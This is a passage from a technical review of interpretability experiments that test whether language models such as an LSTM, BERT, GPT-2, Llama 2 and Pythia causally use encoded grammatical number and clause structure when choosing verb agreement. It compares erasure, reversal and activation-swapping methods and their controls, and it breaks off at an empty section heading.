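In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied the English LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues found the long-range number units a year later. They trained probes to predict the main verb's number from the model's internal values at each word. On average, a probe on the second layer's cell state was right 91% of the time in sentences where the model chose the correct verb form, but only 65% in sentences where it chose the wrong one.

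In sentences where the model got the verb wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared, and they fell below chance after the attractor. Lakretz and colleagues, in contrast, found that the long-range units held the correct number in nearly all of the model's errors. The two studies used different sentences, but both findings could be true of one model, because a probe on the whole layer also picks up the short-range units, which switch to the attractor's number.

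Giulianelli and colleagues then tried to repair the errors at the subject. They ran the model on the test sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, paused it right after the subject, and compared the probe's prediction with the correct answer. They then moved the hidden vector and the cell state one step towards that answer:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - 0.5\,\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\,E(\mathbf{h}),$$

where $E$ is the probe's error. If the probe is linear, this step runs along its weight vector and is longest when the probe is most wrong. The model processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

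Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the 41 original sentences, a net gain of 3 sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the 369 nonsense versions, a net gain of 18. Before the correction, the model scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests" after "An official estimate issued in 2003" (−5.70 versus −5.75). The correction lowered the score for "suggest" to −6.44 and barely changed the score for "suggests", which rose to −5.69.

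Probes on later words also became more accurate, even those on gates the researchers hadn't changed, so the model must have carried the correction forward. This is good evidence that the probes' directions affect the verb. But the researchers had to supply the right answer for each sentence, and most of the errors remained. Testing whether the model depends on these directions requires removing them.

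### Erasing number from BERT

Lasri and colleagues took Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues' collection and replaced the verb with a gap. They then used INLP to erase number from one layer of BERT at a time, either at the subject or at the gap. The table shows how many percentage points of agreement accuracy BERT lost, and how many it lost when they removed the same number of random directions instead.

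| Layer | Erased at the subject | Random, subject | Erased at the gap | Random, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 32 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 1 |

BERT relies on number information at the subject in the lower layers and at the gap in the top three layers. A loss of about 30 points may mean that hardly any usable number information was left, since BERT could still default to the more common number. Removing random directions did almost no harm after layer 0, although INLP removed as many as 70 directions from the subject's vector.

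At layer 8, one of the middle layers, a probe could read the verb's number from the gap almost perfectly. Yet erasing the number there did not lower agreement accuracy, and erasing it at the subject lowered accuracy by only 4 points. BERT has four more layers in which attention can bring the number back from other positions. Lasri and colleagues checked this by training new probes on the later layers after each erasure. Agreement accuracy fell only where those layers failed to recover the number at the gap. BERT can therefore do without the encoding at the gap in layer 8, even though it is easy to decode.

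### Nouns and verbs use different directions

BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Lasri and colleagues trained separate number probes on nouns and verbs and compared their weight vectors. The vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions in the first six layers and were nearly perpendicular in later layers. In the lowest layer, a probe trained on verbs systematically assigned the wrong number to nouns. One reason is that some words can be either a noun or a verb. "Hit" is singular as a noun but plural as a verb, so the two probes must give the same word vector opposite labels.

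The difference also matters for the model's behaviour. Erasing the verb directions at the subject or the noun directions at the gap did not harm agreement. This is a more demanding control than erasing random directions, because both sets encode number, only for a different kind of word. The result also makes it unlikely that INLP caused the earlier losses merely by removing too much.

A probe trained on both nouns and verbs predicted the number of each, and even that of the missing verb, with near-perfect accuracy, as if they shared one encoding. Erasing the probe's directions at the subject affected the model's choice of verb, but erasing them at the gap had little effect. In Lasri and colleagues' terms, the encoding the probe found at the gap was largely spurious.

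### How number gets from the subject to the verb

The erasure results show that number moves from the subject to the gap somewhere before layer 9. To find where, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention over ranges of layers by setting the relevant weights to zero in every attention head. When they stopped only the gap from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by about 10 points at most, and blocking layers 6 to 10 caused nearly all of that drop. When they stopped every position from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by up to about 40 points, with the largest drop from blocking layers 2 to 8. Blocking any single layer had practically no effect.

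They concluded that the transfer happens between layers 3 and 8 and that most of the information travels through other words. The larger loss also suggests that BERT can't usually infer the number from other clues, such as the subject's determiner.

The experiment shows that an indirect route exists and is usually enough, but the two figures don't measure how much the model relies on each route. If the gap can get the number either directly or through another word, blocking the direct route does little damage even if the model normally uses it. Blocking all attention to the subject removes its meaning as well as its number.

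### Reversing the subject's number

Hao and Linzen tested whether BERT's encoding of number is also enough to set the verb by trying to make BERT treat singular subjects as plural and plural subjects as singular. Their sentences had a relative clause between the subject and a missing "is" or "are", as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy". They trained INLP probes on 4,000 vectors taken from subjects and used the resulting directions to flip and stretch the encoding of number. They repeated the experiment with five different training samples.

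They count the intervention as successful only if accuracy falls close to zero, as it should if the intervention reverses the subject's number. If accuracy falls only to about 50%, the intervention may have just erased the number.

The effect was largest with eight directions and a strength of $a = 5$. With these settings at layer 8, reversing number at every position raised BERT's error rate from 8.3% to 84.6%. A perfect reversal should produce an error rate of 91.7%, because BERT would get wrong every sentence it originally got right, and vice versa. The observed rate is about 7 points below that.

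Changing the hidden state at only the subject's position in layer 8 left BERT's accuracy at 57.5%. This fits the small effect Lasri and colleagues found at that layer, and suggests that several positions encode the subject's number by then.

In layers 10 to 12, neither version of the intervention had any effect. Hao and Linzen suspected that they were using the wrong directions, since they had trained the probes at the subject. When they trained new probes on vectors from the gap and changed the vector there, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%, about as low as a perfect reversal would bring it. Evidently, a probe can fail to detect an encoding because it was trained at the wrong position. A linear encoding is also less surprising at layer 12 than at layer 8, because only BERT's output stage follows layer 12.

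The results were similar in 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting weights, so they aren't a peculiarity of one training run.

### What happens when another verb repeats the number?

The 57.5% average combines types of sentences with very different results. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows the number of the missing verb, "is". In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" also agrees with "author", so BERT could work out the number without the subject. Hao and Linzen call "admires" a redundant cue.

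In sentences without a redundant cue to the subject's number, changing the encoding at the subject's position alone brought BERT's accuracy close to zero in layers 0 to 6. In sentences with such a cue, changing the encoding there had no effect, and neither did changing it at both the subject and the second verb. Hao and Linzen conclude that a redundant cue makes BERT spread the subject's number over several positions.

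But spreading can't be the whole explanation. At layer 0, each vector depends only on its own word and its place in the sentence, so only the vectors for "author" and "admires" can encode the number. Reversing it in both should have flipped the number of the missing verb, but Hao and Linzen report no exception for that layer. They found their directions at subjects, which are nouns, and BERT probably encodes the number of verbs differently, so the intervention may have left the number of "admires" intact. In higher layers, this explanation is hard to distinguish from spreading without repeating the test with separate directions for the second verb.

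### Does the encoding determine the verb?

Hao and Linzen claim that linear encodings fully determine how BERT conjugates verbs. They contrast this with earlier interventions, which reduced accuracy only somewhat, so the models could have relied mostly on other, perhaps nonlinear, encodings.

Their reversal is stronger evidence than a shift in the odds. Random damage could push accuracy towards 50%, but it wouldn't make BERT choose the wrong form in 85% of sentences across singular and plural subjects. The problem is the strength of the intervention, because $a = 5$ multiplies each coordinate by −4 instead of −1.

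For example, suppose a model has two encodings of number, both +1 for a plural subject, and the probe finds only the first. The model adds the first encoding to 1.5 times the second and chooses a plural verb if the total is positive.

| Intervention on the first encoding | First encoding | Second encoding, weighted | Total | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | plural |
| Erase ($a = 1$) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | plural |
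| Mirror ($a = 2$) | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | plural |
| Overshoot ($a = 5$) | −4 | 1.5 | −2.5 | singular |

The first encoding contributes less than half of the total in normal use, and the model gets the verb right without it. The first encoding can still override the second if its signal is strong enough. Success at $a = 5$ therefore shows that an encoding can control the verb, but not that it normally does.

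In BERT, lower strengths and fewer directions gave the same pattern with smaller effects. This is evidence against extreme values causing the whole result, but it also means that an exact mirror image reverses the verb less often. The best additional evidence comes from Lasri and colleagues, whose erasure had no strength to tune and lowered BERT's score by about 30 points. The two studies together make a good case that BERT needs a linear encoding of number and can be controlled through it. "Fully determine" is a stronger claim, and Hao and Linzen themselves note that their sentences followed a uniform template and that BERT might also use typical word combinations or the wider context in natural text.

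They also tested whether their eight directions encode anything besides number by applying the intervention to every word except nouns and verbs. This didn't raise BERT's perplexity on those words, while the same intervention along eight random directions multiplied it by 52.8 on average. Lasri and colleagues had removed far more random directions with hardly any damage, so the damage here probably comes from stretching the coordinates rather than losing them.

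The check suggests that the intervention does little harm to words like "the" and "happy", but this may be because their coordinates along the number directions are close to zero, so multiplying them by −4 changes almost nothing. The check does not show whether the intervention also disturbs the meaning of nouns and verbs, which have the largest coordinates.

### Setting the number in GPT-2 and Llama 2

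In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 Large and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which predict the next word instead of filling a gap. They used LEACE to find a single direction for grammatical number in the vector from which each model computes the probabilities of the next word.

They wanted to know how much number information lies along this direction and how much lies in the rest of the vector. Measuring what remains after erasure can give the wrong answer. For example, if speakers of a language always used "walk" with plural subjects and "go" with singular ones, then even after a perfect erasure of number, the rest of the vector would still indicate whether the verb is about walking or going, and so reveal its number.

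Guerner and colleagues therefore broke the correlation between the two parts by keeping one part of the vector from the current sentence and taking the other from randomly chosen contexts, much as in resample ablation. If the "walking" part occurs equally often with singular and plural number components, it no longer indicates the number. They measured the result by how well the model's own predictions indicate the number of the next verb, so they needed no additional classifier.

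| Share of the original number information | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed when the number component is random | 78% | 76% |
| Preserved when only the number component is kept | 52% | 55% |

One direction accounts for most of the information about number, but how well it works depends on the surrounding sentence. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the rest of the information reflects correlated features that cause errors in LEACE or a nonlinear encoding of number. Replacing the number component did almost no damage to the information about which verb comes next.

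They then tried to set the number themselves. To make a verb plural, they kept everything else in the vector and inserted number components from contexts with plural verbs:

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{set to plural}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{g}\,\sim\,\text{plural}}\big[P(\text{word} \mid \mathbf{h}_{\text{rest}} + \mathbf{g}_{\text{number}})\big].$$

Both models then favoured the requested verb form almost as often as the intact models had favoured the correct one. When the researchers erased number instead, accuracy dropped on plural verbs, which were less common in the test set. Inserting values avoids the main weakness of reversal at $a = 5$ because every inserted value occurs in real text, though its combination with the rest of the vector may still be new to the model.

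There is a reason to expect success at this point in a model, however. GPT-2 and Llama 2 score each word by the dot product between the final vector and an output vector for that word, so

$$\log\frac{P(\text{are})}{P(\text{is})} = (\mathbf{u}_{\text{are}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{is}})\cdot\mathbf{h},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ stands for the output vectors. For any one verb, the preference between its two forms is linear in the final vector by construction. The informative part of the result is that a single direction works for many different verbs. It doesn't reveal how the earlier layers encode number.

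The method also failed for the gender of French adjectives in a smaller French GPT-2, where trying to set the gender worked worse than erasing it. Guerner and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the model. They also conclude that one can control a feature without having identified exactly how the model encodes it, since they could set the verb's number with a direction that did not contain all the number information.

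### Swapping a single coordinate at every layer

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) provides evidence about the earlier layers, from interventions throughout Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, three of which test subject-verb number agreement. Each item in those three is a pair of sentence beginnings that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The guard behind the managers" and "The guards behind the managers".

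For a direction $\mathbf{w}$ of length 1, the intervention gives the first sentence's vector the coordinate it has in the second:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \big(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{other}} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}\big)\,\mathbf{w}.$$

This intervention has no strength to choose, unlike Hao and Linzen's reversal. The score is the change in the log odds between the two verb forms, so 0 means no effect and 3 means the odds changed by a factor of about 20. For each task, Arora and colleagues took the position with the largest effect in each layer and averaged those effects over the layers.

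They compared several ways of choosing the direction, including a probe, the difference between class averages, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and distributed alignment search (DAS). LDA multiplies the difference between the averages by the inverse of the covariance matrix. DAS trains the direction so that swapping the vector's component along it makes the model produce the other sentence's verb. The table shows the results for the 31-million-parameter model, with the effect of swapping the entire vector for comparison.

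| What is swapped | "the guards behind the managers" | "the guards that hated the manager" | "the guards that the customers hated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire vector | 3.31 | 3.93 | 4.02 |
| DAS direction | 3.62 | 4.56 | 4.44 |
| Probe direction | 3.28 | 3.88 | 3.95 |
| Difference between averages | 2.37 | 2.84 | 3.42 |
| LDA direction | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

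Swapping one coordinate along the probe's direction had at least 98% of the effect of swapping all 256. This is strong evidence that, in this small model, a single direction carries nearly all the information about the subject's number that a position passes on to the verb. In the 14-million-parameter model, swapping one coordinate had between 91% and 96% of the full effect.

The DAS direction had a larger effect than the entire vector, which is suspicious because a single coordinate can't contain more information about the other sentence than the whole vector does. The excess probably comes from training, which rewards any direction that pushes the output the right way. Arora and colleagues tested for this with a control in which the model had to produce "dog" and "give" in place of the two verb forms. The model should have no mechanism for doing this, but DAS still achieved large effects.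 After they subtracted the control, the probe did better than DAS on all three agreement tasks.

The LDA result illustrates the difference between decoding number from a model and finding what the model uses. In theory, LDA finds the best linear boundary between two classes with the same bell-shaped spread, yet swapping along its direction had hardly more effect than swapping along a random one. As in the earlier two-unit example, the best classifier may put weight on a unit without number information to cancel a disturbance. LDA's inverse covariance matrix tends to produce such weights, and Arora and colleagues had to estimate it from only 400 training vectors.

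Ordinary probes are prone to the same problem. In tuning runs on all 29 tasks with the 31-million-parameter model, a penalty on large weights raised the probe's average effect from 1.77 to 2.26. Arora and colleagues do not establish why. The reason may be that a strong penalty pulls the probe's weights towards the difference between the class averages, which is less sensitive to such disturbances.

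They also traced how information moves between positions in the 1-billion-parameter model, but for constructions other than agreement. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" makes "any" a possible continuation. Its effect passed through "that", then "has", then "landed" in successive layers. The model moved this information more directly early in training and added the intermediate steps later. BERT's indirect transfer of number may therefore be typical of how transformers move information between distant words.

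The probe seems to work about as well in larger models. Its average effect over all 29 tasks was between 3.1 and 3.7 in every Pythia model from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. However, these figures measure shifts in the odds, as do Studdiford and Misra's 2026 results for Qwen3-VL, and such shifts may be too small to change which verb the model chooses.

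## Do models use encoded clause structure to choose the verb?

A model can encode the number of each noun correctly and still choose the wrong verb form. In "the skater that the officers love is happy", the model's vectors contain the number of both "skater" and "officers" when it reaches the main verb, "is", but only one of them determines the correct verb form. The words "that the officers love" are a relative clause, a clause that modifies a noun. In English, a verb inside this clause agrees with "officers" and a verb outside it agrees with "skater". To follow this rule, a model has to encode whether the verb it is predicting is inside or outside the clause.

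Interventions on number reveal little about whether a model uses clause structure to choose the verb. Erasing number ruins agreement in a model that does, but also in one that always agrees with the first noun. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces how number gets to the verb in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The route consists of ten neurons at the subject, one attention head, and eight neurons at the last word before the verb. Replacing all of these with their average values reduced the model's preference for the correct verb (in log odds) by 78% in sentences with a prepositional phrase and by 76% to 86% in sentences with a relative clause. But the researchers looked for the ten neurons at a position they already knew to be the subject's, so the result doesn't explain why, in "the keys to the cabinet", the head retrieves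 the number of "keys" rather than that of "cabinet".

### Syntax units in the LSTM

In the English LSTM, the long-range number units work only if their gates open and close at the right words. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that could control this timing. They used tree depth, roughly the number of phrases and clauses still open at a word, as a stand-in for sentence structure. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth is 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are".

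Depth usually grows with a word's position in the sentence, so a network could appear to encode depth when it only encodes position. To separate the two, Lakretz and colleagues selected 4,033 words from 1,303 generated sentences so that every combination of position (7 to 12) and depth (3 to 8) was evenly represented. A linear regression on the activity of all units then explained 85% of the variation in depth in new sentences. A few units, which they called syntax units, had unusually large weights in this regression.

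Large weights only show that the units help to decode depth, so the researchers zeroed all the syntax units at once and compared the damage with that from zeroing 1,000 random sets of the same size.

| Sentences | Condition | $p$ against random sets |
|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars greets | SP | below 0.001 |
| the boys near the car greet | PS | 0.052 |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | SP | 0.011 |
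| the boys near the car kindly greet | PS | 0.034 |
| Wikipedia sentences | mixed | 0.024 |

The syntax units evidently matter more than most random groups, but the evidence is weaker than for the number units. The study gives no accuracies for this ablation, so the damage could be large or small. A standard correction for five tests would require $p$ below 0.01, and only the result in the top row meets that threshold. A drop in accuracy also doesn't show what the units contribute, since losing units that helped to store number would lower accuracy too.

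The more specific claim is about one syntax unit, 1150, whose activity rises from the subject to the main verb and then drops abruptly. The activity stays high even when a relative clause puts another verb between the subject and main verb, so the drop isn't simply a response to the first verb after the subject.

Unit 1150 also has exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both long-range number units. For one of their forget gates, we can write

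$$f_t = \sigma(w\,h_{1150} + r),$$

where $h_{1150}$ is the syntax unit's output, $w$ is the weight of the connection and $r$ is the sum of all other inputs. If $r$ is 0 and unit 1150 is silent, the gate is at 0.5, and after three words only an eighth of the stored value remains. If unit 1150 adds 3, the gate rises to 0.95 and 86% of the value survives. These numbers are invented, but the signs match the network. The weights from unit 1150 to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep what they have and ignore new nouns. When its activity turns negative at the end of the dependency, it pushes them to update.

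This explanation fits everything Lakretz and colleagues observed, but it rests on activity plots and connection weights. The ablation covered the syntax units as a group, and unit 1150 did not stand out when the researchers zeroed each unit separately. A direct test would cut only the connections from unit 1150 to the number units' gates. If the explanation is right, the number units should then lose the subject's number before the verb, or the attractor should interfere with it.

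### Moving the verb into a relative clause

Ravfogel and colleagues designed their 2021 reversal method, AlterRep, for this kind of question. They left BERT's encoding of number unchanged and changed whether the vector at the missing verb marked that position as inside or outside a relative clause.

The researchers found the relevant directions by training INLP classifiers to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. All the verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense. A form like "liked" is the same for singular and plural subjects, so the classifiers could not pick up number from the verbs. The researchers also paired "my cousin that liked the book hated movies" with "my cousin liked the book and hated movies". The word "book" is inside a relative clause only in the first sentence, so a classifier that only recognised words would fail.

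They kept eight directions and changed the vector only at the missing verb, in one layer at a time. One version of the intervention made all eight classifiers place the verb inside the clause, and another made them all place it outside. In both versions, they multiplied the size of each coordinate by four. They then measured the error probability,

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{P(\text{wrong form})}{P(\text{wrong form}) + P(\text{correct form})},$$

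using only the forms "is" and "are". If BERT uses the clause boundary as English grammar requires, marking the verb as inside the clause should affect some sentences and not others.

| Sentence, with the verb missing | Predicted effect of marking the verb as inside | Result in BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| the skater that the officers love … happy | more errors | up to 14 percentage points more |
| the officers that love the skaters … nice | none | no significant change |
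| the officer … nice | none | no significant change |
| the bankers knew the officer … nice | none | no significant change |

The increase appeared in the middle layers, 5 to 8 of 12, and was largest at layer 7. The error probability rose from about 8% to roughly 22%, so BERT still favoured the correct verb on average. By contrast, Hao and Linzen's reversal of number made BERT choose the wrong verb in about 85% of sentences. The clause marking at the missing verb influences BERT's choice, but changing it at one position in one layer is far from enough to control that choice.

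Marking the verb as outside the clause, which is correct in these sentences, lowered the error probability by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars overlapped. There was little room for improvement. In sentences BERT had originally got wrong, the error probability fell by up to 16 points, and with some settings the intervention corrected up to 30% of the choices.

Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, such as those without "that" ("the skater the officers love"), but with smaller effects. BERT's encoding of the boundary therefore seems partly shared across types and partly specific to each.

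The effect also appeared in the middle layers of BERT-large (12 to 17 of 24). In most of the smaller BERT models, marking the verb as inside the clause increased errors at one or two layers, but marking it as outside did not. The smallest model, which has two layers, did not show the effect.

### Why only the middle layers?

In every layer above the word vectors, a probe could detect with more than 90% accuracy whether a word was inside a relative clause. But changing this information had the predicted effect only in the middle layers.

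The number experiments may explain this timing. Lasri and colleagues found that number moves from the subject towards the missing verb mainly between layers 3 and 8, and that BERT relies on the number stored at the verb's position in the top three layers. Clause information can affect which noun's number reaches the verb only while attention is still moving number there. The number has arrived by layer 10, so changing the clause marking at that point may be too late.

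This is a plausible reading of two separate studies, but neither tested it. Ravfogel and colleagues also warn against reading too much into layers where altering the vector had no effect, because the nonlinear layers above may transform it in ways that a linear method can't anticipate.

### Why it matters which sentences change

The AlterRep result is stronger evidence than a drop in BERT's accuracy alone would be, because the hypothesis predicts which sentences should change and in which direction. Almost any damage to the vector can lower accuracy. The table compares the hypothesis's predictions with what we would expect if the intervention had a different effect.

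| What the intervention changes | Attractor, verb marked inside | Attractor, verb marked outside | No attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clause the verb belongs to | more errors | fewer errors | no change |
| Information about number | more errors | more errors | more errors |
| The vector in general | more errors | more errors | more errors |

All three explanations predict the increase in errors in the column for verbs marked as inside. Only a change of clause also predicts the other two columns. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random subspaces to check whether altering any eight directions would produce the same pattern. The error probability sometimes changed slightly in BERT-base, but not in the predicted way.

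The sentences without attractors also show when the intervention is too strong. When the researchers multiplied the coordinates by six instead of four, errors increased in these sentences too, and they increased more at eight. The intervention was then changing more than the encoded clause structure. Without these sentences, the larger effect of the stronger intervention might have looked like a better result.

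However, the predicted drop in errors was clear only in sentences that BERT had got wrong. Random noise that pushes the two probabilities towards 50% would also reduce errors in those sentences, so they are weaker evidence for distinguishing between the explanations than the other sentences are.

An effect can also be hard to see in easy sentences. Raising the error probability from 8% to 22% multiplies the odds of an error by about 3.2. If the error probability for a sentence without an attractor starts at 1%, the same change in the odds raises it to only about 3%. Comparing odds rather than probabilities would show more reliably whether the intervention affected the easy sentences.

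Another possibility is that the eight directions control how strongly the verb follows the nearest noun, regardless of clauses. That would explain why only sentences with attractors changed. "The bankers knew the officer … nice" is some evidence against this, because the nearest noun is the subject, so making BERT ignore it should increase errors. Sentences with attractors in prepositional phrases, such as "the skater near the officers", would be a better test because they have no relative clause, but the study did not include them.

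### Two readings of the same sentence

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) uses sentences in which both verb forms are correct, which avoids the problem that damage to a model can look like error. In "the woman saw the boy and the dog … falling", the missing verb is "was" if only the dog was falling and "were" if the woman saw both falling. The nouns are the same in both cases, so only the structure determines which of them form the subject.

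They trained a probe to predict the number of links between any two words in the sentence's tree. They then chose one of the two trees and repeatedly adjusted BERT's vectors to make the probe's output fit it. This resembles the correction that Giulianelli and colleagues applied to an LSTM, but it takes many steps and targets a whole tree instead of grammatical number.

When Tucker and colleagues used a three-layer neural network as the probe on a large BERT model, the tree with two falling animals raised the probability of plural verbs, significantly so in layers 6 to 14 and some others. From layer 4 to layer 21, that tree led to significantly more plural predictions than the tree with only the dog falling. The same procedure produced both sets of vectors, so general damage would not explain a consistent difference between them.

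A linear distance probe had a weaker effect. Probes for depth, the distance from a word to the top of the tree, decoded depth well but had no consistent effect on the verb. So BERT appears to use something related to the distances between words, but there is no such evidence for depth, which Lakretz and colleagues had used to find their syntax units. In a BERT model trained further to answer questions, none of the probes changed the answers consistently, even though the model's vectors still encoded the trees.

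The method gives less control than AlterRep over what changes. Its probes were trained on ordinary newspaper sentences, where a phrase like "the boy and the dog" often comes with a plural verb. A search that fits the vectors to that structure might therefore add plural information directly. Training the probes only on past-tense sentences, as in AlterRep, would reduce this risk.

### Tests on models that predict the next word

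Unlike BERT, which sees the words on both sides of the missing verb, a model that predicts the next word sees only the start of the sentence, whose structure may still be ambiguous. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) studies this ambiguity in GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL with sentences that begin "even though the band left the party". "The party" may be what the band left or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on".

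Eisape and colleagues trained probes to predict the next step in building the tree, then used probes trained with dropout to alter the vectors in favour of one of the two structures. With the most successful probe, continuations that fit the chosen structure became more likely in several layers of both models. In layer 2 of the smaller model, continuations like "went on" became about eight times as likely. (The paper also gives this change as 3 nats, but that would be a factor of 20, while a factor of 8 is 3 bits.) Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms, and continuations that both structures should have affected equally did not behave as expected. The experiment measured the choice of continuation rather than verb number, so it is only indirect evidence about agreement.

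More recently, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) swapped the internal representation of a main verb to change the type of clause that follows it. In one direction, the swap was predicted to move the subject of the embedded clause farther from the question word and closer to its own verb. Both changes occurred, with a few exceptions. General damage would be unlikely to move the two distances in opposite directions, but the experiment shows an effect on the model's vectors, not on its choice of verb.

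The learned features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) suggest how a model might mark the words it should skip. Some features in the agreement circuit respond to relative pronouns such as "that", which begin the clause between subject and verb. The circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share over 85% of their features, including many that detect the start of either. The model may therefore have a fairly general marker for phrases that separate the subject from the verb, less specific than the clause boundary Ravfogel and colleagues had in mind.

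Attention could also affect verb choice, since it determines which noun's information reaches a given position. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four heads in GPT-2 Small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences like "the flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to "bed", then checked whether the model would assign a higher probability to a continuation that suits a bed ("made") than to one that suits a flower ("blooming").

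Their score compares the sentence with two simpler ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{blooming} \mid \text{full sentence}) - P(\text{blooming} \mid \text{the bed is})}{P(\text{blooming} \mid \text{the flower is}) - P(\text{blooming} \mid \text{the bed is})},$$

where each probability is relative to the two continuations alone. A score of 1 means that the model continues as if "flower" were the only noun, and 0 as if "bed" were. They predicted that the average would fall below 0.5 if the heads determine which noun counts as the subject. It fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

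The comparison with random heads was mixed. By this score, four random heads had a larger effect than the subject-verb heads in 12.3% of simulations, above the 5% limit for significance. By a measure based on all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, just below the limit. The experiment used 48 sentences and intervened at "is", after the point where the model chooses between "is" and "are". It tests whether these heads link the verb to its subject, but not whether they help to choose the verb's number.

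Yao and colleagues found a much larger effect in Pythia, where replacing a single head's output with its average reduced the preference for the correct verb by 67%. They chose that head for its effect on the verb, while Timkey and Linzen took theirs from earlier work that chose heads by where they attend. The models and measures also differ, but the contrast is a reason not to infer a head's importance from its attention pattern.

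In a much simpler model, attention to the subject can be essential. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on artificial agreement sentences with up to three attractors. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the upper layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. Accuracy had been above 99% regardless of the number of attractors, so the models were not simply agreeing with the nearest noun. But if the subject always comes first, a model that learned to attend to the first noun would do just as well.

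The main experiments used sequences of nested brackets, where the model must match each closing bracket to the right opening one. Blocking attention to that opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4. Removing the directions that encode depth had no effect on the harder versions of the task. Interventions on the vectors that attention uses to compare positions showed that the encoded depth and distance help direct attention, even though the model can do the task without the directions found by the probes.

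## If accuracy falls, was the removed feature the cause?

When agreement accuracy falls after an experimenter erases grammatical number from a model's internal vector, the model may have needed that feature, but three other things can cause the same fall. The erasure may have damaged the vector so badly that the model can do very little. It may have removed a second feature that usually has the same value, such as the number of the noun nearest the verb. Or it may have added a signal that never occurs in normal use and pushes the model towards the wrong verb. A control that detects one of these problems may not detect the others.

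### General damage

The amnesic probing experiments of Elazar and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell general damage from the loss of one feature. They used INLP to erase six properties from BERT's final vectors, then measured how often BERT's output stage still predicted the right word. In the first version, the word was visible in the input, so BERT only had to reproduce it. The intact model was right 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

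| Property erased | Directions (of 768) | Accuracy after erasure | After random removal | True label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Dependency label (subject, object and so on) | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Named-entity label (person, place and so on) | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
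| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

Erasing coarse part of speech (12 classes) lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by less than 5, so losing that many dimensions can't explain most of the drop. The result for dependency labels is much weaker evidence, even though the drop was larger. Erasing them removed 738 of 768 dimensions and lowered accuracy by 87 points, but random removal lowered it by 82, so only the remaining 5 points could be related to dependency labels.

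In the second version, BERT had to infer a hidden word from its context, and the intact model was right 57% of the time. Erasing dependency labels now nominally removed 820 directions, more than the vector has, so nothing was left. Accuracy was 4.67% after both erasure and random removal, presumably the score for predicting the same word every time. This result therefore doesn't show whether BERT uses dependency labels. Coarse part of speech again passed the test, with accuracy of 33.28% after erasure and 54.55% after random removal.

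The words BERT gets wrong can also help identify the cause. When the word was hidden, erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". English has so few determiners and conjunctions that knowing the missing word is one of them nearly identifies it, while knowing it's a noun leaves thousands of options. Losing part of speech would therefore produce this pattern. Random removal left accuracy on determiners at 84%.

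How well a probe could decode a property barely correlated with how much erasing that property hurt performance (rank correlation of about 0.09), though the comparison covered only six properties.

### Giving the true label back

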